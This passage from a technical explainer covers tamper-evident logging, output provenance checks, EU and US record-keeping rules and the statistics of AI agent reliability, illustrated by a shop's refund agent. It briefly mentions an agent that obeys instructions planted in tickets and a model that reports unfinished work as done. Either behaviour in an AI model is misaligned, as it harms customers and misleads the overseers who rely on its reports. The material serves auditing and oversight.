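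Someone who deletes the last entry doesn't have to repair the chain, because entries 1 and 2 still match their hashes and each other. The two remaining entries form a valid chain, which would suggest that the model had requested a refund and that the shop had not paid one.

### Outside witnesses, signatures and Merkle trees

An outside party can close both gaps by storing the number of entries and the latest hash. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan that works this way. Anyone can check its chain without a key or the vendor's permission, but the chain alone cannot prove that it contains every record. A witness that had stored "3 entries, 2f60" would expose either the altered chain or the shortened one. If the shop runs the witness itself, only the shop can rely on the result. Kuan has an interest in this argument because he plans to fund his work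 by selling a hosted witness service, but the argument follows from the arithmetic above.

The shop can rewrite a record undetected until the witness next collects the latest hash. If the witness collects it hourly, at 14:00 and 15:00, the shop has 57 minutes to rewrite the refund decision made at 14:03. For consequential actions such as refunds, the harness could send the latest hash to the witness and wait for confirmation before calling the refund tool. This would delay each refund by a fraction of a second, but the shop could no longer rewrite the request undetected after the payment goes wrong.

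A digital signature ties an entry to whoever holds a secret key. An outsider can't recompute the chain unnoticed because they can't produce the new signatures, but the key holder can still sign a false history. Keeping the key in a separate service that signs each position in the log only once makes this harder, provided the person who wants to change the log doesn't control that service. A log that must still be credible in ten years also needs a fresh signature or timestamp whenever an algorithm it relies on is about to become unsafe.

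Checking one entry against the end of a long chain requires the hashes of every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries,

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

To prove that entry 2 is in the tree, the shop gives the auditor h₁ and H(h₃, h₄). The auditor computes h₂ from the entry itself, combines it with these two values and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor can therefore check the refund entry without receiving other customers' tickets. A proof of similar size shows that today's tree extends yesterday's without changing its existing entries.

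The same roots also help detect when the shop gives different readers different versions of the record. The shop could build one tree that includes a manager's approval and another that doesn't, and each would pass every internal check. But the two trees would have different roots, so if the auditor and the customer both compare their root with the one the witness holds for the same number of entries, at least one of them will find a mismatch. Public logs of website certificates have relied on this kind of comparison for more than a decade.

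### Receipts, and intact records that are still wrong

None of these measures ensures that an entry is accurate. If a bug makes the harness record "refund $240" when the tool sent $420, the chain will preserve the error. The best evidence then comes from a system unlikely to have made the same mistake. The payment company could return a signed receipt containing the reference 8814-4, the amount, the time and a hash of the request it received. Ren and colleagues list receipts signed by the receiving system among the kinds of evidence strong enough for independent review.

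Receipts can also reveal omissions if someone compares the totals. Suppose the payment company lists 412 refunds for November and the shop's traces contain 411. The reference missing from the traces identifies the refund with no recorded decision. The payment company could also block unlogged refunds by refusing any request that doesn't include the hash of a log entry. No such cross-check exists for steps that stay inside the harness, such as reading a stored note.

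Even a complete record of the request can differ from what the model processed. Shah and Kathrotia report a test on seven families of open-weight models in which an agent abandoned a line of work, but the server kept the cached keys and values from it. The abandoned text was absent from the next request, yet it changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. A cache normally holds no information beyond the tokens that produced it, but this one no longer matched the tokens in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the fault mainly in serving sessions that stay open after a line of work is abandoned, and they advise recording the server's cache and session identifiers with each action, or noting that the server doesn't provide them.

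Many records can also be lost at once. Kuan told Zorz that Hugging Face, in its own account of the July intrusion, reported roughly 17,600 agent actions over five days and said that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved.

### Checking which model produced an output

The shop's record names the model as "support-model, build of 2 October" because the provider's server reported that name. A hash chain protects the name from later changes but does not show that this model wrote the refund request. The provider might have served a cheaper, compressed copy of the weights or a different model.

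Someone with the model's weights can check a recorded output by recomputation. The verifier runs the recorded context and output through the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the text again, and checks whether the model would have chosen each token with the recorded random draw. Even on an honest server, rounding can change the token when the draw falls close to the edge of the range that selects it. A single mismatch of this kind proves nothing, so the verifier allows some tolerance and adds up the evidence over many tokens.

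*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a test of this kind that needs only the output tokens and a shared random seed. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished normal weights from weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered sample scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A second version, in which the provider also supplies a short fingerprint of the model's activations, also reached an AUC above 0.999 with two tokens.

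*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) also uses fingerprints of activations, which take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 160 kB for a run with 20,000 output tokens. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. A provider who knows the method might find a subtler substitution than those tested. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would give a company that checks a million calls a year about a thousand false alarms to investigate.

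If a server gives bitwise identical results, like the one Qin and colleagues built, the verifier could require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. The verifier would still need the original weights and a matching set-up, so only the provider or an auditor it gives access to could do this for a commercial model.

Another option is trusted hardware, in which a chip measures the software and weights that the server loads, then signs the measurement with a key built in by the manufacturer. The shop compares the signed measurement with the published one. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) found that running a model in the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 reduced throughput by 4 to 8 percent, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs. But *TEE.fail* (October 2025) described an attack that extracted signing keys from protected server processors with equipment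 costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and the provider, which is the party under examination, has that access.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider computes the output and a proof that the output follows from weights the provider has committed to. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, but generating it takes far more computation than generating the answer. *zkLLM*, by Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), needed up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was less than 200 kB. At that speed, proving the 20 model calls of an ordinary agent run would take up to five hours. A shop could reasonably ask for a proof of one disputed call if the provider had planned for it, but proving every call would be impractical.

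If the weights are public, a renter whose provider offers none of this can still compare the service's outputs statistically with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared 31 commercial services for open-weight Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 produced a different distribution of outputs. Such a test covers the service only on the day someone runs it, so it cannot establish which model answered the refund ticket on 12 November.

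### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify, such as assessing whether people are creditworthy. A shop's refund agent isn't on the list, but a bank that used a similar agent to decide on loans would be covered. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own agent is both provider and deployer.

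| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Over the system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least 6 months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least 6 months |
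| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most serious other cases |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person affected | None stated |

Article 12 describes what logs are for but specifies little about what they must contain. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires logging of events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it once it is on the market, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. It has no list of minimum contents for logs of loan decisions, for example. Only remote biometric identification systems have such a list, and they must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

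Article 18 of the Act requires documents on a system's design, quality management and declared conformity to be kept for ten years, while Article 19 requires logs of what the system did to be kept for at least six months. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces both articles in the Act's 2024 wording. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan in January 2028 and the person complains in September. If the bank deleted its logs after six months, it could still describe its agent in detail but could not explain the refusal.

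Six months is only the minimum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a bank should expect loan disputes to last longer than six months. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Mahale's requirement R10 goes further and would keep each run's record for as long as the documentation.

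Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report immediately after finding a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before telling the authorities. An engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions in response to an incident could break this rule. Counterfactual replays on a separate copy of the system would not break it if the original stays unchanged.

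According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation covers decisions based on almost all the systems listed in Annex III. It applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects someone to a similar degree, and if no other EU law already provides the right. The deployer must give the explanation, even if the provider holds most of the logs.

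### The postponement, and what applies now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging duty for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26. The stated reason is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

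Articles 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention. Mahale concludes that the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before anyone has to keep the logs that could support an explanation. That follows from the dates, but two provisions make a bank's current duties less certain. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so they are postponed too. And under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts such systems from Article 86 as well, though public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

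Sources disagree about when the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents begins. In draft guidance announced on its *AI Act* page (2025), the European Commission expected the duty to begin in August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives that date. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. A provider that prepares for the earlier date avoids the risk of missing the deadline, and it will need its logs if an incident occurs, whichever date applies.

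The European Union explains that, under the exemption for existing systems, further units of the same type and model stay exempt "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". An agent's operator may switch to a new model every few months, and a provider may change the model without changing its name. If either counts as a significant change of design, the logging duty will cover more agents in December 2027. An operator who hasn't recorded model versions will find it hard to argue that an agent is still exempt.

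The Commission's AI Office can now also order an operator of a system it supervises to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. An operator that automatically deletes logs after six months therefore needs a way to suspend the deletion.

### The draft European standard

Technical standards will supply much of the missing detail. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The draft standard for logging is prEN 18229-1, the first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. CEN opened it for comment on 28 May 2026 and lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date, which would leave providers six months before the duty begins. The draft has no legal effect yet and may change.

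The draft defines traceability for Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is reconstruction in the sense used so far, and it does not require re-executing the system or identifying the cause of an individual decision. A log might meet this definition and still fall well short of Mahale's level L2.

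The draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so a missing approval for an agent's action would be something to log. Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which for some decisions could take much longer than six months.

Private standards are moving faster. Kuan reports that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires tamper-evident logs of agents' actions, and that insurers have begun to ask about such logs.

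### Financial rules in the United States

Securities brokers in the US have kept protected records for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires them to keep records such as ledgers for six years and others, including order records and business communications, for three years, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. Brokers can keep electronic records in storage that prevents rewriting and erasure. Since 2023 they can instead use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail that records every change and deletion, identifies who made it, and allows the original to be recreated.

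The second option resembles a well-kept agent log, but the rule was written when a person or a fixed program placed the order. The rule does not mention prompts, model versions or random seeds. A firm might argue that its agent's messages are not business communications, and a regulator might disagree. Ren and colleagues point out that order records still show what an agent ordered but no longer show why, because the logic is not written down anywhere.

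Banks once had broader guidance, SR 11-7, on how to validate and monitor the models they use. In April 2026, SR 26-2 and the parallel OCC Bulletin 2026-13 replaced it. Ren and colleagues report that both documents describe generative and agentic AI as new and fast-changing and exclude it from their scope. A bank remains responsible for what its agents do, but the guidance doesn't specify what evidence about an agent's decision an examiner would accept.

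### What the rules leave undefined

The EU and US rules were written for different purposes, but they leave similar gaps for an operator deciding what to store. Neither Article 12 nor Rule 17a-4 requires enough data to run a model call again. Article 12 also doesn't specify what most logs must contain, or require a hash chain, an outside witness or any other protection against the operator's own changes, although the draft European standard has a section on log protection.

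The AI Act also requires a party to keep only the logs under its control. In an agent run, the bank may hold the harness's log, the model provider the record of the serving software, and a data company the log of what its tool returned. Each could comply and still delete its part on a different date, which could make the run impossible to reassemble. But the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A bank that builds its own agent could use that agreement to secure a shared run identifier and a common retention period.

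It is also unclear how much causal evidence an explanation under Article 86 needs. To describe the "main elements" of a refusal, as the Article requires, a bank could list the inputs the agent received or test which of them changed the outcome. Mahale argues that nobody has established what an agent's record must contain to support an explanation based on such tests.

### Long retention and the erasure of personal data

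An operator that responds to these gaps by keeping everything for ten years faces limits under privacy law. The amended Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected, apart from narrow exceptions, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Under the GDPR, an operator may keep personal data only for as long as the purpose of the data requires, and people can ask the operator to erase it. The operator may refuse while it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a duty under EU or member-state law. A duty under US law, such as the one in Rule 17a-4, does not by itself qualify for that exception, so a broker active in both the EU and the US can face conflicting demands.

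The shop can justify keeping the full record of the refund while the customer might still sue. After that, it would need a reason to keep the ticket, the order record and the model's reasoning about a named person. A sensible policy would keep full contexts for as long as disputes are likely, keep the sequence of steps and their hashes for longer, and suspend deletion of any run that someone has challenged. The shop could also store less from the beginning. Kuan's package keeps only hashes and redacted summaries of the values in a call, which protects customers but leaves an engineer without the data needed to re-execute the run.

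Erasing an entry would seem to break the chain, since nobody can recompute a hash without the content. The solution is to build the chain from hashes of the content instead of the content itself:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, cₖ), where cₖ is the hash of entry k's content.

If the shop erases the content of entry 2 but keeps c₂, anyone can still verify that the entry existed, that it came between the lookup and the payment, and that entries 1 and 3 are unchanged, but not what entry 2 contained.

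Someone may still be able to recover the content behind a plain hash by guessing. Suppose c₂ covers only an order number and an amount. With 10,000 possible order numbers and 30,000 possible amounts up to $300, an ordinary computer can hash all 300 million combinations in minutes and find the match. Such a hash may still count as personal data. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which require a secret key to compute, for identifiers, and an encrypted or access-controlled store for full text.

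The shop should use a different key for each entry, or at least for each customer. It can then erase one customer's data by deleting the content and its key, and nobody can use the remaining hash to guess the content. With a single key for the whole log, the shop would have to either keep the key, which would let anyone who has it test guesses against the hash, or delete it and lose the ability to verify any other entry. But if the customer later produces a copy of the ticket, the shop can't check it against the log without the deleted key.

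The log should record the erasure in a new entry with the date, the entries affected, the legal ground and the person who approved it. Otherwise an auditor who finds a hash without content cannot tell a lawful erasure from the removal of evidence.

Copies are the hardest part of erasing data. The refund ticket's text also appears in the contexts of later model calls, and perhaps in a summary or a note the agent stored about the customer. The operator can find every copy that needs erasing by following forward the same links an investigator uses to trace a decision back to its sources. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the conversation behind a stored note for as long as the note exists, so that the note's origin remains traceable. If the shop erases the ticket, it should therefore delete the note as well. Otherwise, the agent may act in a later run on a statement whose source nobody can check.

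## What a history of recorded decisions shows about reliability

The shop has intact records of many past decisions, and its manager wants to use them to estimate how often the agent will make a wrong refund next month. This is a question about reliability, the probability that the agent does its task acceptably over a stated period and range of conditions. Replaying old decisions instead measures repeatability, which is how often the agent does the same thing when given the same input again.

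### Repeatable agents that are wrong

Let wᵢ be the share of tickets of kind i, and fᵢ the chance that the agent decides such a ticket wrongly. The agent's failure rate is

F = Σ wᵢ fᵢ.

If each ticket has one right and one wrong decision, the agent is repeatable when every fᵢ is close to 0 or 1, whatever the value of F. Suppose 2 percent of tickets contain a planted instruction, and one agent always obeys these instructions but makes no other mistakes. Its replays always match, but it fails on 2 percent of tickets. Another agent has a 0.1 percent chance of a random error on any ticket. Its replays occasionally differ, but it fails one-twentieth as often, and a shop that has measured the rate can set money aside for the errors.

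Real agents can also be consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by four models and counts a model as consistent on a task if its runs used at most two different sequences of actions. On easy tasks, three of the models were right 6.8 to 16.5 percentage points more often when they were consistent. On hard tasks, models were consistent in 61 cases, and the grader marked 52 of those wrong. About 70 percent of the cases marked wrong were real errors, and the rest were grading mistakes.

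Repeating one task also shows little about how an agent handles others. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave consistently within a task and still lack a coherent strategy across tasks.

### The case for treating variation as a hazard

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control. These industries treat variation as a defect in itself. Flight software and reactor protection systems have to respond the same way every time, because a good average is little help to an operator who cannot predict the next response.

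Variation also makes testing and diagnosis harder. If an agent always fails on the same tickets, an engineer can find out what they have in common and send similar tickets to an employee, but if the failures fall on different tickets each time, there may be no common feature to find. Confirming a repair also takes longer. If a random fault appeared once in 1,000 runs, an engineer needs almost 3,000 clean runs after the fix to be 95 percent confident that the rate has fallen at all. For this reason, Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks the US standards institute to have evaluators report whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones.

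Customers also object to inconsistency, because an agent that approves the same refund in only three of five attempts treats people with identical claims differently. The company may have to defend that in court.

Repeatable faults are easier to exploit than random ones. A customer who discovers that a certain template produces a refund can publish it, and every copy will work. Random errors are also easier to reduce. If the model makes a wrong decision 10 percent of the time, independently, the harness can run the model three times before paying and follow the majority. This lowers the error rate to 2.8 percent, but it doesn't help with an error the model makes every time.

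Repeatability is therefore valuable for finding and fixing failures. It does not measure how often they happen.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 validation tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They divided reliability into four dimensions.

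| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent repeat its results, actions and costs? | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults with probability 0.2, changed data formats, five rewordings of each task |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its success? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
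| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | GPT-4o judges the traces |

The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1 percent.

Consistency has three equally weighted parts. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs agree in success or failure. Trajectory consistency compares the kinds of action in different runs and their order. Resource consistency measures how much the use of resources, such as time and tool calls, varies between runs.

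The February preprint had an error in its formula for outcome consistency. Princeton's *Methodology* page still showed the old version in March:

consistency = 1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p̂ is the share of a task's K runs that succeeded and s² is their sample variance. (The original adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) For outcomes that are only 0 or 1, s² equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). With five runs, the ratio is therefore 1.25 for any task with mixed results, the formula gives −0.25, and the software raised negative scores to zero. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the mistake and the correction:

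consistency = (2p̂ − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Preprint formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The old formula could only separate unanimous tasks from all others. Figures based on it still circulate, including the range of 30 to 75 percent in *New Paper*, where Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give their own summary of the preprint.

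The corrected formula describes the observed runs and does not estimate a long-run value. An agent that succeeds half the time at random would score 0 over very many runs but averages 0.20 over five, because the results in some sets of five agree by chance. The score therefore depends on the number of runs, as does the share of unanimous cases.

Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in the tracker's averages over both benchmarks. The least accurate agent gets 16.7 percent of tasks right but has the fifth-highest consistency score, 0.80, because it mostly fails the same tasks each time.

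Rabanser and colleagues found that models released over 24 months improved greatly in accuracy but only slightly in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some lost accuracy when the same request was worded differently. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund.

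Two of the dashboard's pages show how little data some comparisons use. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show that accuracy rose from 60.3 to 79.5 percent between these models, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, rather than the five runs the study describes. In that case, all three runs had the same outcome on 20 tasks for GPT-5.2 and 21 for GPT-5.5, so the difference in consistency comes from a single task. Consistency also depends heavily on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

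Under the corrected formula, an agent with accuracy a has an average outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², so 95 percent accuracy guarantees at least 0.81. This partly supports an objection some critics would raise, that accurate enough agents will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are still far from that level on realistic tasks. They also acknowledge that reliability's progress, though slow relative to accuracy's, may not be slow in absolute terms. A straight line through their preprint's results would reach perfect reliability in three years, though they expect each further reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before.

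The study used one harness per benchmark and set the temperature to zero where possible, which may make agents look more repeatable than they are in normal use. As of 25 November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker has no results for the latest models.

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is

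C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, its estimated chance of five successes in a row is 8,568 / 15,504, or 55 percent.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, applied these measures to newer models. Their benchmark has 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. They reset the simulated company's database before every attempt and afterwards checked it for wrong, missing or extra changes. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50 percent of attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.53 percent. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, scored 57.37 and 17.60 percent.

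If Opus 5 had the same 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03 percent. The actual figure is far higher because the model succeeds every time on nearly half the tasks, and all its failures are on the others. An operator could look for what those other tasks have in common. This would help less with Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 89.35 percent of the tasks at least once but only 10.93 percent every time, so its result varied on about 78 percent of them.

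*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends comparing pass^k with the value expected if attempts were independent and had a constant success rate. A large gap is a sign that attempts share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty, a prompt template or cache state.

Pass^k is useful for choosing an agent, but how often the agent fails the shop's customers depends on its single-attempt success rate on the tickets the shop actually receives, because each ticket normally gets one attempt.

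### What a record without failures proves

Rabanser and colleagues do not estimate the probability of failure in the classical sense because, they argue, nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for agents in general, which tasks an agent will face, or under what conditions it will operate. One shop can settle all three for one job, since its outcome rule defines a wrong refund, its records show which tickets arrive, and its configuration fixes the conditions.

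The 3/n rule for repetitions that all agree also applies to decisions that are all correct. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent refund decisions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Wrong decisions in the record | Decisions needed to show a rate below 0.1 percent |
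|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |

The shop should choose the number of decisions beforehand. If it keeps adding decisions after each failure until the result looks good enough, its real confidence is below 95 percent.

The payment company counted 412 refunds in November. At that rate, 2,995 refunds would take more than seven months. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in their summary that an autonomous agent in a high-stakes job needs 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before unpredictable errors stop mattering. Showing 99.999 percent accuracy would take about 300,000 refunds without a mistake, or about 60 years at the same rate.

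Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained why a track record can't demonstrate very high reliability. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate would take some 340,000 years of operation without such a failure. They also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a year without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another year without failing. By similar reasoning, 2,995 correct refunds give about an even chance that the next 2,995 will all be correct. A shop that needs stronger assurance has to get it from something other than the track record, such as a spending limit in the refund tool that the model cannot override.

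### Why replays are not new observations

Replaying one decision 1,000 times, even with fresh random draws each time, would show the engineer only how often the agent refunds that particular ticket. The next customer's ticket will have different text, dates and order details.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, calculate how much each kind of repetition contributes. If an evaluator samples M tasks at random and runs each one N times, the variance of the average success rate is

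Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M.

Here ρ is the agent's true chance of success on a task, and τ² is the variance of ρ across tasks. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs per task shrinks only the second.

Suppose the agent has a 90 percent chance of success on half of all tasks and a 50 percent chance on the other half. Then τ² is 0.04 and the average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.17.

| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | Standard error, percentage points |
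|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

A thousand different tasks give a more precise estimate of reliability than 100,000 runs of the same hundred tasks. Repeated runs are still the right method for studying one disputed ticket or checking whether failures are systematic.

### Conditions for relying on a track record

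The bound of 3/n assumes that the agent stayed the same, the recorded cases resemble future ones, the shop notices failures, the decisions are independent and the records are complete. Each assumption can fail in a way that makes the agent look better than it is.

The decisions counted must all come from the same version of the agent. If the provider replaced the model after 2,000 of the 2,995 refunds, the new model has a record of only 995 decisions. If none of those failed, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 percent. Changes to the instructions, tools or stored notes can matter as much as a new model.

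Recorded decisions may not represent the cases an agent will face later. A record from the summer may include few of the disputed returns that arrive after Christmas. An attacker's tickets will not resemble past ones, because the attacker looks for whatever the agent handles badly. Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

A count of recorded failures includes only those that someone detected, and a customer who receives too much money may never complain. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, so nothing in the agent's reply or tool calls revealed the failure. Jarmak reports a similar case in coding, where one model submitted finished work in every trial but solved only 44 percent of the problems according to an external test. If the shop detects half of all wrong refunds,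 a record of 2,995 decisions with no detected failure shows only that the failure rate is below 0.2 percent, not below 0.1 percent.

Outcomes on similar tickets tend to be correlated. When customers copy a template from the same website, for example, the agent tends to get all of their tickets right or all of them wrong. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of a group of similar tickets and r is the correlation of outcomes within it. For 3,000 decisions in groups of 30 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The record is then equivalent to roughly 770 independent decisions, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.4 percent.

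**Complete records.** Suppose 0.1 percent of the logged runs failed, but the shop has no log for 2 percent of its runs. If all the missing runs failed, the overall rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021, or 2.1 percent.

This is the worst case, but missing runs are rarely random. A run that crashes halfway through a payment is more likely to have gone wrong and more likely to leave no log. No number of additional logged successes can bring the worst case below 2 percent. The shop has to find the missing runs, for example by comparing its log with the payment company's list, or at least find out what happened to a random sample of them.

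### Testing a new version on old cases

By the time the shop has seven months of refunds, it will probably want to change the model. The count of successes then starts again, but the recorded cases are still useful as tests. The engineer can send the recorded contexts from step 3 to the new model and score its decisions with the same outcome rule, without waiting for customers or moving any money.

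Because both versions decide the same cases, the engineer can compare them case by case, as Jarmak advises. Suppose the old version was wrong on 10 of 2,000 cases and the new one is wrong on 6. If both were wrong on 4 of the same cases, the new version fixed 6 failures and introduced 2. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the new version is better. The two new failures are still worth examining individually, since one of them might be a $10,000 refund.

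Comparing whole runs is harder, because the record has no reply for a call that the old version never made. Leaving out the runs with such calls would bias the comparison, because those are the runs where the versions differ. Suppose the engineer replays 500 runs. In 440 of them, every call the new version makes has a recorded reply, and two of those runs fail. In the other 60, the new version makes a call that has no recorded reply. Its failure rate on the full set could then be anywhere from 0.4 percent, if none of the 60 would fail, to 12.4 percent, if all of them would.

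The engineer can narrow this range by rebuilding the shop's systems as they were at the start of each run and letting the agent use them freely. Li and colleagues' benchmark works this way, with a simulated customer and a fresh copy of the database for each attempt. For such a test, the operator must have saved the database's starting state, including records that the old agent never read, and not just a log of replies.

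If the engineer has adjusted the instructions until the new version passes all 2,000 old cases, that result no longer estimates how the version will do on new tickets. Keeping some cases aside until the final test avoids this. A cautious shop would then let the new version handle a small share of live tickets, with an employee approving its refunds, while the version builds its own record.

### Detecting drift

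An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody at the shop changes anything. A provider may update a model, a tool may start returning dates in another format, or customers may begin to ask for different things. Rabanser and colleagues recommend running the same tests at regular intervals to catch gradual decline.

Failures are too rare for the failure rate to reveal a change quickly. If the rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent at 412 refunds a month, the shop makes about ten wrong refunds a year instead of five, and it would take a long time to distinguish that from chance. Changes in common events show up sooner, so the shop can track the share of tickets that end in a refund, the average refund amount, the number of tool calls per run and how often the agent hands a ticket to an employee.

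A change in these figures could come from the agent or from the customers. To find out which, the engineer can re-execute the same set of recorded contexts every week. Because the contexts stay the same, a lasting shift in the results points to the model, its settings or the serving software.

Suppose the set has 200 contexts and 4 percent of the decisions normally differ from the recorded ones. The engineer expects about 8 differences a week and could investigate if there are 17 or more, which would rarely happen by chance. If the true rate doubled to 8 percent, a single week's test would find 17 or more differences less than half the time. A gradual change may therefore take several weeks to detect, and adding up the weekly results helps. The fixed set also becomes less representative as customers' tickets change, so the shop should add new cases regularly and keep a core of old ones for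 comparison.

### Auditing a random sample

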